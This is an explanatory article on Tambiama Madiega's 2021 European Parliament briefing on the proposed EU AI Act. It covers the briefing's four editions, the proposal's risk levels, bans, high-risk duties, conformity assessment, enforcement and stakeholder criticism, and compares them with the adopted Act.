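# Tambiama Madiega's 2021 European Parliament briefing on the proposed AI Act

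## What is the briefing, and what was it written for?

"Artificial intelligence act" is a twelve-page briefing about the European Union's plan to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Tambiama Madiega, a policy analyst at the European Parliament, wrote it for the Parliament's members and their staff in November 2021. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had put forward a draft regulation on AI (the proposal) on 21 April that year. The proposal would have banned a few uses of AI, attached conditions to a larger group of "high-risk" uses and left most others alone. Madiega (2021) calls it "the first ever attempt to enact a horizontal regulation of AI", meaning a single law that covers every sector. After three years of amendment and negotiation, the proposal became Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 (the Act).

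### EPRS and its series on draft laws

Madiega's employer, the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), is the Parliament's in-house research department. Its mission is to give members, their staff and the committees independent analysis of EU policy, and it says it produces nearly 1,000 research publications a year. The briefing belongs to a series called "EU Legislation in Progress", in which EPRS aims to cover every substantial proposal for an EU law at every stage. According to Ferguson's *Legislation in progress* (2015), an analyst follows the proposal through the Parliament, keeps in touch with the committee staff who handle it, and updates the briefing as the discussion develops, so each edition is a snapshot of the proposal at that point. The briefings normally cover the purpose of the proposed law, the changes it would make, the existing rules, and the views of interested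 groups, national parliaments and the EU's two advisory committees. Later editions add the amendments, the negotiations and the final vote.

Dunn (2016), in *European Parliament Research Service EPRS*, gives the maximum length of a briefing as twelve pages, compared with 36 for an EPRS "in-depth analysis". Madiega used all twelve to cover a proposal of 85 articles and nine annexes, its history and the reactions to it, so most points get only a sentence or two.

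Madiega holds a PhD in law from the European University Institute in Florence and specialises in digital topics such as e-commerce, telecoms and intellectual property, according to the OECD's short biography, *Tambiama Andre Madiega*. In September 2021, Madiega and an EPRS colleague, Hendrik Mildebrath, published a longer paper on the regulation of facial recognition, which the briefing recommends for more on that subject. Madiega also wrote at least the October 2023 version of the Parliament's public tracking page for the law, which Maria Niestadt has since taken over.

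### Where the proposal stood in November 2021

For most EU laws, the Commission proposes a text to the European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council of the EU, which is made up of ministers from the national governments. Each can amend the text in up to three rounds, called "readings", and it becomes law only when both have adopted the same wording. They agree on more than 85% of these laws in the first reading or at the start of the second, according to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*. They often reach agreement through trilogues, which are informal meetings between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission.

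In the European Parliament, a committee works on a proposed law before the full Parliament votes. One committee member, the rapporteur, drafts a report with amendments, and "shadow" rapporteurs from other political groups negotiate over it. The full Parliament usually votes on the basis of the committee's report, according to the Parliament's own account of the procedure.

Very little of this had happened when Madiega wrote. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the Socialists and Democrats group, had become rapporteur in June 2021. The briefing's front page names the Committee on Internal Market and Consumer Protection as the responsible committee but marks the assignment "provisional", and the next step it announces is a draft report. (The Parliament later put the civil liberties committee in joint charge, with Dragoş Tudorache as a second rapporteur.)

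The Council was no further along. Portugal, which held its presidency in the first half of 2021, had circulated a progress report in June. Governments broadly supported the Commission's aims but had questions about the definition of an AI system, the scope of the law and the requirements for high-risk systems, and home affairs ministers worried that the law would restrict the police too much. Governments were still sending in detailed comments. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a working paper of 18 November, compiles those of 17 member states on the first 29 articles and four of the annexes. So the first edition contains no amendments from either institution and is a guide to the Commission's text for people who were about to start amending it.

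### The problems the Commission wanted to solve

Madiega traces the proposal back to 2017, when the Parliament asked the Commission to assess the impact of AI and draft an EU framework for it. In two later resolutions, the Parliament called for a law setting ethical principles for AI and robotics and another making operators of high-risk AI liable for damage without proof of fault (strict liability).

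The Commission itself began with non-binding measures, chiefly the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of 2019. In its White Paper of February 2020 it set itself two aims, to promote the use of AI and to deal with the risks of certain uses. A public consultation followed, and by April 2021 the Commission had concluded that existing law on data protection, discrimination and consumer safety was not enough. Its impact assessment, the study in which it justified the proposal, identified six problems:

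1. AI increases the risks to people's safety and security.
2. It also increases the risk of violations of fundamental rights and of the EU's values.
3. Public authorities lack the powers, procedures and resources to check that AI complies with the rules.
4. Companies hold back from developing or using AI because they cannot tell how existing law applies to it.
5. Mistrust would slow AI development in Europe and make the EU economy less competitive.
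6. Piecemeal measures obstruct a cross-border market for AI and threaten the EU's "digital sovereignty".

Half of the list is about commerce, and so is most of the legal basis. The Commission rested most of the proposal on the EU's power to harmonise rules for the single market (Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union), and used its data protection power (Article 16) for the rules on biometric identification. Critics who judged the proposal as a human rights law were therefore judging it by only some of the Commission's aims. Madiega reports the six problems without assessing them, but points readers to Hubert Dalli's July 2021 EPRS appraisal of the impact assessment.

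### The product-safety model

The Commission based how the law would work on the "new legislative framework", a package of measures from 2008 that governs how manufacturers bring many kinds of goods, such as teddy bears, to the EU market. Readers need to understand this system to follow much of the later argument about the proposal, but Madiega gives it only one short box.

The toy-safety law contains general requirements. For instance, a toy for children under three must not have parts small enough to choke on. The technical detail, such as how hard a tester should pull on a teddy bear's eyes, is in a *harmonised standard*, which a European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request. The manufacturer may meet the requirement in some other way, but if the bear follows the standard, the authorities presume that it meets the law.

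Before selling the bear, the manufacturer must carry out a *conformity assessment* to show that the bear meets the legal requirements. If harmonised standards cover all the relevant risks and the manufacturer has followed them, it can do the assessment itself, which is called *internal control*. Otherwise it must use a *notified body*, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to do such assessments. The manufacturer then signs a declaration, puts the *CE marking* on the bear and may sell it anywhere in the EU. The marking is the manufacturer's own statement, and no public authority approves the bear in advance. *Market surveillance authorities* check products already on sale and can order their withdrawal.

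The law requires more outside checking for some products than for others. The maker of a simple bandage can assess it alone, but the maker of a pacemaker always needs an outside assessor, called a notified body.

In the proposal, the *provider* has the manufacturer's role. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The *user* is the organisation that operates the system (called the "deployer" in the Act). If a bank buys software to score loan applications, the software company is the provider and the bank is the user. The applicant is neither, which is one place where the analogy with toys fits poorly.

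In an endnote, Madiega makes the small mistake of describing the 2008 framework as three directives, which each member state has to write into its own law. The instruments listed are two regulations, which apply directly, and a decision, and one of the regulations dates from 2019.

### How Madiega chose and arranged the material

The briefing follows the standard order of the series. After the background, it describes the proposal in a little over four pages, covering scope, definitions, levels of risk, enforcement and support for innovation. It then gives nearly three pages to reactions, first from organisations and then from academics, and ends with the state of the procedure. Some of the standard contents are very thin. Madiega names the five national parliamentary chambers that had commented on the proposal and gives the date the European Economic and Social Committee adopted its opinion,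 but does not report what any of them thought.

According to the disclaimer on its last page, the briefing is background material for members and staff of the Parliament, the author is solely responsible for its content, and no opinion in it represents an official position of the Parliament. According to an endnote, the section on stakeholders offers only "a flavour of the debate" and is not exhaustive.

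The section's selection of views is fairly even. Five of the eleven organisations it names speak for business: the Big Data Value Association, AmCham EU, the European Enterprises Alliance, the European Digital SME Alliance and the Centre for Data Innovation, a think tank that Madiega describes as representing large online platforms. Another five are campaign or advocacy groups: Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, European Digital Rights (EDRi), the consumer organisation BEUC and Climate Change AI. The eleventh, the Centre for European Policy Studies, is included because its experts disputed the Centre for Data Innovation's estimate of what the law would cost. The cost estimate is the only objection for which Madiega cites a direct rebuttal. The section names no trade unions or individual AI companies.

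The academic section has a narrower base, with Madiega drawing most of the expert criticism from three papers, all from the second half of 2021. *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI*, by Smuha and others, supplies four of the points in the text. *The European Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Ebers, Hoch and colleagues writing as members of the Robotics and AI Law Society, supplies another four. The third paper, by two law scholars, supplies two more. The briefing's "experts" are mostly lawyers, and this section includes almost no computer scientists or economists.

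One of the campaign groups' statements cited in the briefing is older than the proposal. In the paragraph on the risk-based approach, Madiega reports that civil rights groups, including EDRi, want the EU to ban the "indiscriminate or arbitrarily-targeted use of biometrics" in publicly accessible places and to limit AI in border control and predictive policing. In the June 2023 edition, this sentence links to an open letter, EDRi's *Civil society call for the introduction of red lines* (2021), and its wording matches the letter's closing demands almost exactly. The letter is dated 12 January 2021, more than three months before the Commission published its proposal, and the signatories write that they are still waiting for it.

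The demands were still relevant in November because the Commission had only partly met them. But the letter is not evidence of what these groups thought of the Commission's text, and especially not that they "generally welcome" its risk-based approach, as Madiega's paragraph says at the start. The campaign side is also less varied than the number of names suggests. According to EDRi's announcement of the letter, *Civil society calls for AI red lines* (2021), 61 other organisations backed it, including Access Now and AlgorithmWatch.

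### Four editions under one number

EPRS has published four editions of the briefing under the same title and document number, PE 698.792, but the editions differ greatly.

The second edition, *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2023), came out in June 2023, when the Council and the Parliament had each settled a negotiating position. It set out both positions and added a box on general-purpose AI, because ChatGPT had appeared in the meantime. To make room, Madiega cut the list of six problems and some of the 2021 reactions. The third edition (Madiega, 2024) came out in March 2024, when negotiators had reached a political agreement and the Parliament was about to vote on it. It reduced the account of the Commission's text to little more than a page and dropped Access Now's objections. The fourth edition (Madiega, 2024) followed in September 2024, a month after the Act entered into force.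 It marks the procedure as complete and puts most of the 2021 reactions into the past tense. EPRS now covers the Digital Omnibus on AI, a Commission proposal of November 2025, as a separate file in *EU Legislation in Progress*, the index of the series, so a fifth edition seems unlikely.

As a result, a reader who looks up "Madiega 2021" may land on a text about the finished law, including rules for general-purpose AI models that the proposal did not contain. The official page, the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, still has "2021" in its address but describes only the fourth edition. The EPRS blog post is dated 18 November 2021, but Madiega's byline reads "4th edition, updated on 02.09.2024". The Parliament's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), lists the briefing as a June 2023 publication but links to it by its 2021 number.

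Academic citations have the same weakness. *The E.U.'s Artificial Intelligence Act* (September 2023) assesses the law from the standpoint of ordoliberalism, a German school of economic thought which holds that the state should set and police the rules of competition. Its reference list includes the briefing under EPRS, with the shared 2021 address. By the time the paper came out, that address probably already led to the second edition.

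The safest way to tell which edition a copy is from is the month printed next to the document number at the foot of the front page. Copies of the first edition can still be found outside the Parliament's website, including one at Venice International University. EPRS's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a reading list from that February, reproduces that edition's summary.

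## Which uses of AI would be banned, regulated or left alone?

The proposal would regulate AI mainly by what people use it for, with stricter rules for riskier uses. Madiega shows this as a pyramid with four levels: banned uses at the top, then high-risk uses, then "limited-risk" uses, and everything else at the bottom. For limited-risk systems, the only duty would be to give people certain information.

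### The four levels

Article 5 of the proposal would have banned four practices:

1. Manipulating people with "subliminal" techniques, which they cannot consciously notice, in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm.
2. Exploiting the vulnerabilities of a group of people due to their age or disability, with the same kind of harm.
3. Social scoring by public authorities, which means rating people's trustworthiness by their behaviour or personality and treating them worse as a result.
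4. Live remote biometric identification by the police in places open to the public, for example by comparing the faces of passers-by with a list of suspects.

The proposal would have banned public scoring schemes that penalise people in a setting unrelated to the behaviour recorded, or out of proportion to that behaviour. An example of the first kind is a city that gives residents a worse chance of a nursery place because it has rated them poorly for unpaid fines and noise complaints. Other kinds of public scoring would have stayed legal.

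The ban on live face recognition had three exceptions. Police could use it to search for specific victims of crime, including missing children, and to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific and imminent threat to life or safety. They could also use it to find suspects in 32 types of crime taken from the European Arrest Warrant, if the crime carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. A member state first had to pass a law allowing such use. A judge or an independent authority then had to approve each case in advance or, in an emergency, during or after the search. Because of their opt-outs from EU policing law, the ban would not have applied to Denmark and would have applied only partly to Ireland.

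An AI system could count as high-risk in two ways. One was through product law: AI that is a safety component of a product, such as a surgical robot, would be high-risk if EU law required an outside body to assess that product. The other was through Annex III of the proposal, a list of specific uses in eight areas:

- biometric identification and categorisation (identifying people at a distance)
- critical infrastructure (safety systems for road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity)
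- education (deciding admissions, marking exams)
- employment (selecting applicants, deciding on promotion or dismissal)
- essential services (scoring loan applicants, deciding on benefits, dispatching ambulances)
- law enforcement (predicting reoffending, judging the reliability of evidence)
- migration, asylum and border control (checking travel documents, helping to decide asylum claims)
- justice and democratic processes (helping judges to research and apply the law)

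CV-screening software is on this list, under employment. Its provider would have to manage its risks, use suitable training data, keep records, make human oversight possible and ensure that the software was accurate and secure. The provider could sell it only after a conformity assessment showed that these requirements were met. Classification depends more on the software's purpose than on its technology, so software that sorts documents would be high-risk if it sorted job applications but not if it sorted invoices.

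Article 52 set much lighter duties for limited-risk systems. The provider of a customer-service chatbot would have had to design it so that customers knew they were talking to a machine, unless this was obvious. Organisations using emotion recognition or biometric categorisation (using physical features to sort people by sex, age or ethnic origin, for instance) would have had to tell the people exposed to it. Users of deepfakes would have had to disclose that the content was artificial. The proposal made exceptions for some police work and for deepfakes used in free expression or the arts.

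The proposal created no new duties for AI systems at the bottom of the pyramid, such as spam filters. The European Commission said in its press release *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021) that the vast majority of AI systems belong there. Their providers could adopt voluntary codes of conduct, in which they might promise to follow the requirements for high-risk systems or to pursue other goals, such as environmental sustainability.

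The pyramid works less well for software that border guards use to judge from travellers' faces whether they are nervous, because two of its levels would have applied at once. The software would have been high-risk, since Annex III covered systems that border authorities use "as polygraphs and similar tools or to detect the emotional state" of a person. The duty in Article 52 to tell people about emotion recognition would also have applied, because it added to the high-risk requirements. The article's police exemption covered biometric categorisation but not emotion recognition, so the guards would have had to tell the traveller.

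The European Commission's home affairs department did not expect this case to arise soon. Its undated slides, *Rules on migration, asylum and border management in the AI proposal*, call the case "hypothetical" and mention only a research project, iBorderCtrl.

### Where the summary differs from the proposal

The four levels come from the Commission's publicity, including its press release. Euronews (2021) described a "pyramidal scheme" with four categories on the day of the announcement. But the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, which accompanied the legal text, names only three: unacceptable, high, and low or minimal risk. The transparency duties apply to certain kinds of system, whatever their level of risk. Madiega's version is a fair simplification for most purposes and misleads only readers who assume that each system belongs on a single level. The European Parliamentary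 Research Service also published the picture separately on its blog, as *Pyramid of risks* (2021).

Some of the other differences matter more to someone drafting amendments:

- **Sale of live face recognition.** According to the briefing, nobody could sell or use such systems for policing, apart from the exceptions. Article 5(1)(d) bans only the use. A company could still sell the technology to police forces for the permitted searches, or to a shopping centre for its own purposes. A legislator who wanted it off the market might wrongly think that the Commission had already proposed this.
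- **Cars and aircraft.** Madiega lists both among the high-risk products and then writes that all high-risk systems would face the new rules. The proposal does treat AI safety components in cars and aircraft as high-risk, but Article 2(2) exempts them from nearly everything else. The Commission would only have had to take the requirements into account when it wrote later rules for those industries. A member of the transport committee could come away with entirely the wrong idea.
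- **Age.** The briefing mentions only physical or mental disability in the ban on exploiting vulnerable groups. This leaves out children, although the Commission's main example of a banned system in its press release was a talking toy that encourages them to do dangerous things. A legislator might propose an amendment to protect children that the text did not need.
- **Biometric categorisation.** It appears in the briefing both as part of a high-risk area and as "low-risk". The confusion starts with the Commission, which put categorisation in the heading of the first area in Annex III but listed only remote identification under it. The low-risk label is therefore right for most categorisation, but readers have no way to tell.

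The briefing names the eight high-risk areas but none of the uses listed under them, so a reader could easily conclude that all AI in schools or at borders would be high-risk. The home affairs slides, however, put chatbots for visa applicants and software that allocates cases to officials in the low-risk group, on the grounds that an applicant who gets wrong information from a chatbot will "only" be disappointed. Madiega also writes that the Commission could update the list "as necessary", but it could add uses only within the eight areas, and a new area would need a new law.

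Other omissions are reasonable in a twelve-page document. Madiega leaves out the conditions for social scoring, the three-year threshold for crimes, and the rule that AI in a toy or lift is high-risk only if the product needs an outside assessment.

The briefing's box on facial recognition is mostly accurate. It explains that the ban is limited to live use by the police, and that schools, shops and transport companies could use the technology if it passed a conformity assessment. But it doesn't distinguish live identification from later identification. Police who ran face recognition on last week's camera footage would be using a high-risk system, not a banned one. Some of the strongest objections to the proposal were about uses like this.

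### Objections to where the Commission drew the lines

Face recognition in public places was one of the most disputed subjects. According to Madiega, BEUC wanted the ban to cover private organisations as well as the police, as did Ebers and others. EDRi demanded an end to indiscriminate or arbitrary use of biometrics. Two official bodies went further in a joint opinion, calling for a general ban on using AI to recognise human features automatically in publicly accessible places. They were the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions.

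The European Commission's reasons for the ban support these critics. In the introduction to its legal text, the Commission argues that live identification affects the private life of much of the population, makes people feel constantly watched and may discourage them from attending demonstrations. Cameras in a shopping centre could do much of this too. The Commission singles out the police because, it argues, a live match has immediate consequences and leaves little chance to check or correct it. This is a good reason to be stricter with the police, but it does not show that private use is acceptable. The Commission could reply that data protection law already restricts private use and would continue to apply.

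A study on biometrics commissioned by the Parliament criticised the proposal's definition of biometric data. The definition came from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and covers only data that make it possible to identify a particular person. The proposal also used it to define emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, so software that infers someone's mood from their heart rate, but can't tell who they are, might have escaped the rules. The study suggested a broader term, "biometrics-based data".

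The study also called for a list of "restricted" applications, which would include live identification "without limitation for law enforcement purposes". The proposal was presumably to apply the restrictions to everyone, not just the police, though Madiega's wording could also mean that the police would face no limits.

Access Now found the bans too vague and asked for more, covering AI that recognises emotions or categorises people by their bodies or behaviour, and dangerous uses in policing, migration and border control. It later turned the border demands into draft amendments. Access Now's *Uses of AI in migration and border control* (2022) asks legislators to ban AI polygraphs and the profiling of individual migrants, and to treat other predictive systems in migration as high-risk. Access Now disagreed directly with the home affairs department, which used its slides to classify AI as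 low-risk when it finds risk patterns in past cases or helps decide which travel routes need more checks. According to the slides, such systems do not target individuals, but they can still determine who gets stopped, and a person on a "risky" route may never learn why.

Critics complained that the Commission was legalising AI polygraphs, but its proposal says that high-risk status does not make a system lawful and that other laws might still forbid it. This helps a traveller only if there is such a law and someone enforces it. Access Now also objected on principle, arguing that better data and documentation will not make an unacceptable method acceptable.

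Smuha and others thought the proposal did not always correctly identify what is wrong with different AI systems, and so gave responsibility to the wrong people. They wanted to ban social scoring, some uses of biometrics, and manipulative systems such as deepfakes. BEUC also wanted to ban social scoring by companies. The memorandum argues that data protection, consumer and digital services law could deal with other manipulative practices that affect adults. This argument is more convincing for misleading advertising than for a private social score that landlords and insurers both use.

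Smuha and others, like the biometrics study, also proposed letting the Commission extend the list of bans without a new law. Both argued that the Commission could already add high-risk uses this way, and that harmful new practices would appear faster than legislators could ban them. But the EU treaties allow such delegated acts only for the non-essential parts of a law, and it is hard to see a ban on a whole type of technology as non-essential. The study tried to address the objection that this power would be undemocratic by placing it under Parliament's supervision.

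AlgorithmWatch rejected fixed lists and argued that the rules should depend on a system's impact on individuals and society, which every operator should assess case by case. A list can miss dangerous uses that nobody foresaw and burden harmless ones. The European Enterprises Alliance, a business group, also wanted high risk to be defined by measurable harm and potential impact.

The drawback of impact assessments is uncertainty. A company can quickly check whether its system is on a list, whereas an assessment depends on the company's own judgement, and the company has a reason to find little risk. The proposal did contain impact criteria, such as how many people a system affects, whether they can opt out and whether the harm is reversible. But the Commission, rather than individual companies, would apply these when adding to the list. The Act later moved slightly towards AlgorithmWatch's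 position by exempting some listed systems that pose no significant risk.

BEUC wanted basic duties of fairness, accountability and transparency for all AI systems, including those with the lowest risk. The Commission had considered mandatory requirements for all AI systems in its impact assessment, but chose to regulate only high-risk ones, with voluntary codes for the rest, mainly to keep costs down and avoid slowing the spread of AI. Most respondents to its 2020 consultation also preferred a risk-based law to one that covered all AI systems.

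Climate Change AI objected that the classification took no account of the climate, and asked for environmental requirements. Some academics made a similar point about systemic risks to sustainability. The introduction to the proposal says that environmental protection should count when judging the severity of harm, but the criteria for adding high-risk uses refer only to health, safety and fundamental rights. Software that helps a company find more oil would not be high-risk, however much carbon dioxide results. The strongest reply is that an AI law is a poor tool for limiting such emissions, since the oil does the same damage whether or not AI found it, though this does not address the energy that AI systems themselves consume.

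The home affairs ministers were worried about the limits on the police, but the briefing mentions this in one sentence and doesn't explain why. The slides suggest that their concerns already had support inside the Commission. Its home affairs department aimed to preserve national police powers over face recognition as far as possible and to limit how much the police must disclose. It also emphasised how many conditions the police would have to meet to use live identification, including having two experts confirm each match. From the ministers' point of view, a search for a missing child might have to wait for a national law, a judge and two experts, although the emergency procedure would shorten the delay.

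### What the Act bans

The Act doubled the number of bans to eight, and they have applied since February 2025. In 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

| Practice | Proposal (2021) | Act (late 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Ban on harmful subliminal techniques | Ban also covers other manipulative or deceptive techniques |
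| Exploiting vulnerability | Ban covers age and disability | Ban also covers a person's social or economic situation |
| Social scoring | Ban for public authorities | Ban for companies too |
| Live identification by police in public | Ban on use, with three exceptions | Similar exceptions, but for suspects in 16 types of crime instead of 32 |
| Predicting whether someone will commit a crime | High-risk | Ban if the prediction rests only on profiling or personality |
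| Collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV for recognition databases | No specific rule | Ban |
| Emotion recognition | Duty to inform; high-risk for police and border authorities | Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons; otherwise high-risk |
| Biometric categorisation | Duty to inform | Ban on inferring race, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation; high-risk for other sensitive traits |
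| Sexual images without consent and child abuse material | Duty to label deepfakes | Ban |

One of these changes began with a compromise text from the Council of the EU (2021), which extended the ban on exploiting vulnerable people to those in a weak social or economic position. The Act also dropped the condition that biometric data must identify someone, which resolved the main objection in the Parliament's biometrics study.

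The campaigners lost most of their demands about public places and borders. The EDPB and EDPS did not get their general ban, and private organisations may still use live face recognition where data protection law allows it. Police can search recorded footage, usually with approval from a judge or another authority. The Act classes AI polygraphs and individual risk assessments at the border as high-risk but does not ban them. Statewatch's *Annex I*, a copy of the Act's list of police and border uses, confirms this. The ministers also won an exemption for national security.

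The EU AI Act's treatment of emotion recognition is hard to defend as consistent. Recital 44 justifies the ban at work and in education by the systems' poor reliability and the imbalance of power between the people involved. Both reasons apply at least as strongly to an asylum seeker facing a border guard. Yet the European Commission's service desk for the Act lists a system that analyses a traveller's verbal and non-verbal behaviour during an interview with border guards as an example of a high-risk system. The Act also weakened a protection in the proposal by removing the duty to tell people about emotion recognition where the law permits its use to detect crime.

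The other requests mostly failed too. Deepfakes are legal if labelled, except for the sexual images banned in 2026. AlgorithmWatch wanted every operator to carry out an impact assessment, but only public bodies and some companies must assess the effect on fundamental rights, and only before they use certain high-risk systems. Environmental damage is still not a ground for adding a use to Annex III. The Commission must review the list of bans every year but cannot add to it by itself. The Parliament and the Council must pass any change, as they did in 2026.

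## Who would check high-risk systems and enforce the rules?

In most cases, providers of high-risk systems would judge for themselves whether their systems met the proposal's requirements. Public authorities would step in mainly after a system was sold. Much of the academic criticism cited in Madiega's briefing is about this arrangement.

### What a provider would have to do

Articles 8 to 15 contain the requirements, which apply in the light of each system's intended purpose. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants would have to:

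- look for risks throughout the software's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and tell customers about those that remain (Article 9)
- train and test the software on relevant, representative data and examine the data for bias (Article 10)
- write technical documentation from which an authority can judge whether the software complies (Article 11)
- build in automatic logs (Article 12)
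- give customers instructions that state the software's accuracy, its known limits and how well it works for different groups of applicants (Article 13)
- design it so that a recruiter can understand its output, overrule it and switch it off (Article 14)
- make it suitably accurate, robust against errors and secure against attack (Article 15)

These requirements set goals but almost no thresholds. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no error rate, and Article 10 sets no limit on bias. The Commission's proposal required training data to be "free of errors and complete", which is impossible for a large collection of CVs. The adopted Act requires this only "to the best extent possible".

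In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, the third academic paper that Madiega relies on, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) found that the proposal only required an employer using the software to follow the provider's instructions. If these asked for little human oversight, the employer had to provide little. The final Act partly closes this gap by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

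The provider would bring the software to market in seven steps:

1. Set up a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data handling and contact with the authorities.
2. Complete the technical documentation.
3. Carry out the conformity assessment, or have a notified body do it where Article 43 requires one.
4. Sign a declaration of conformity, which makes the provider responsible for compliance, and keep it for ten years.
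5. Add the CE marking to the software or its documentation.
6. Register the software in a public EU database.
7. Monitor its performance after sale, correct or withdraw it if it breaks the rules, and report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them.

The provider would have to repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial change to the software. Changes that result from the software learning from new data would not count as substantial if the provider had planned for them in the documentation. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius question this exception because many machine-learning systems would qualify for it.

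Madiega describes the sixth step too broadly, writing that providers of high-risk systems in general would have to register them. Article 51 limits registration to the stand-alone systems in Annex III, as the European Commission's explanatory memorandum also says, so the maker of a surgical robot would not have to register it in this database.

### Two providers and Article 43

The company with the recruitment software would always use internal control, even if it followed no harmonised standards. It would check its own quality management system, compare its documentation with the requirements, and confirm that it had developed the software as documented. A toy manufacturer that followed no harmonised standards would need an outside assessor, so in this respect the proposed rules were less strict for recruitment software than EU law is for toys.

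A company selling remote face identification could choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body only if it had fully applied harmonised standards or the "common specifications" that the Commission could write as a substitute. If it had applied the standards only in part, or if none existed, it would need the notified body. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority would act as the notified body.

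According to Madiega, biometric identification systems "would require" assessment by a notified body. The memorandum and recital 64 of the proposal give the same impression, but only the articles bind providers, and Article 43(1) does not support it. The mistake could lead a legislator to conclude that the most sensitive technology on the list would always be checked independently, and to see no need for an amendment. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had already pointed out that the Commission hoped to have standards in place before the law applied. In that case, they wrote, providers might never need the special notified bodies to which the proposal devotes several pages.

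The Act keeps both routes. It also adds emotion recognition and biometric categorisation to the same group as face identification, and applies the same rule to them.

### Authorities, fines and sandboxes

Each member state would name a national supervisory authority, which would normally also act as the market surveillance authority. Financial supervisors would cover banks, and police systems would fall under data protection authorities or the bodies that already oversee the police. A European Artificial Intelligence Board, chaired by the Commission, would give advice. It would be made up of the national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor.

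The authorities would have full access to training data and could order a provider to withdraw a system that endangered health, safety or fundamental rights, even if it met all the requirements. Madiega reports that they would also have access to source code, but doesn't mention that they would get it only if they needed it to assess compliance and gave reasons for the request.

An authority that restricted a system would have to inform its counterparts in other countries, which would have three months to object, and the Commission would settle any dispute. Some commentators complained that the proposal lacked coordination between countries, but this procedure makes their complaint only partly fair.

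Madiega gives only the highest fine, €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover. For companies, the limit is whichever amount is higher.

| Breach | Proposal: maximum fine | Act: maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €30 million or 6% | €35 million or 7% |
| Data requirements (Article 10) | €30 million or 6% | €15 million or 3% |
| Most other duties | €20 million or 4% | €15 million or 3% |
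| Misleading the authorities | €10 million or 2% | €7.5 million or 1% |

The final Act raised the maximum fine for banned practices and lowered the others. It halved the maximum for breaches of the data requirements, which are the main protection against biased training data.

The proposal also let authorities set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new systems under supervision before selling them. Madiega writes that participants could use personal data "to foster AI innovation", but Article 54 lets them reuse data collected for other purposes only if the system serves a substantial public interest in fighting crime, public health and safety, or the environment. The European Digital SME Alliance wanted sandboxes in every member state. The Act requires them, and the deadline is now August 2027.

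### Self-assessment

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue, based on Article 43 and the enforcement rules, that providers of nearly all stand-alone systems would need no outside assessor, and that the exception for biometrics would lapse once standards existed. The authorities would then hear of problems mainly from providers, since users would report faults to the provider, who would report them to the authority. On this reading, a company could sell biased recruitment software for years before anyone independent examined it.

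Madiega overstates their point by writing that providers could "arbitrarily" classify their systems as compliant. Internal control would require full documentation, and a provider that declared a non-compliant system compliant would risk a fine. The weakness is that nobody outside the provider would have to read the documentation before the system was sold.

According to Madiega, Ebers and others objected that providers would also decide whether their systems were high-risk. This was only partly true. The proposal listed software for ranking job applicants as high-risk, and a provider could not avoid that classification by arguing that the software was harmless. But classification did depend on a system's intended purpose, which the provider stated.

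The Commission defended internal control on the grounds that professional certifiers knew product safety, but expertise in auditing AI was scarce. It therefore considered internal checks, combined with strong enforcement afterwards, reasonable for an early phase. In its 2020 consultation, more than half of those with a view on enforcement, especially business associations, favoured this combination. Under Article 43(6), the Commission could later require outside assessment for the other stand-alone systems without a new law.

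The point about expertise is good, because a certificate from an assessor who does not understand the system may be worse than none. But the defence relies on strong enforcement, and the Commission estimated that supervision would need only 1 to 25 full-time staff per member state, which Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius call "dangerously optimistic". The power to require outside assessment later is also flawed, because the Commission would have to consider whether notified bodies had enough capacity, and these bodies have little reason to build capacity for work that nobody has to give them.

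Smuha and others more modestly suggested exploring independent assessment for certain high-risk systems. The Act did not adopt this suggestion beyond biometrics. It kept internal control for the other seven areas of Annex III, and it kept the Commission's power to change this.

The 2024 Act also made the complaint by Ebers and others more accurate than it was in 2021. Under Article 6(3), a provider can judge that a system on the list is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk of harm, for example if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The provider must document its reasons and register the system, and it cannot exempt a system that profiles people. A program that converts CVs into a standard format might therefore qualify for the exemption, but one that ranks the applicants would not.

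A second addition, the fundamental rights impact assessment, applies to deployers. Before using most Annex III systems, public bodies and private providers of public services must describe whom the system will affect, what harm it could do and how people will oversee it. Banks that score borrowers and insurers that price life or health cover must do the same. They all send the results to the market surveillance authority. The duty covers a city council that uses recruitment software, but not an ordinary private employer that does so. The assessment adds another check, but organisations again carry it out themselves.

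### Who writes the detailed rules?

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that the real rule-making would take place in two private organisations that the proposal does not name, CEN (the European Committee for Standardisation) and CENELEC (its counterpart for electrical technology). In their view, the legal requirements are too general to apply directly, and in practice nearly every provider will follow a harmonised standard, because it brings a presumption of compliance and is cheaper and safer than interpreting the law alone. They add that whoever writes the standard must make political decisions, such as how large a difference in error rates between men and women is acceptable, and that these organisations have no experience with fundamental rights.

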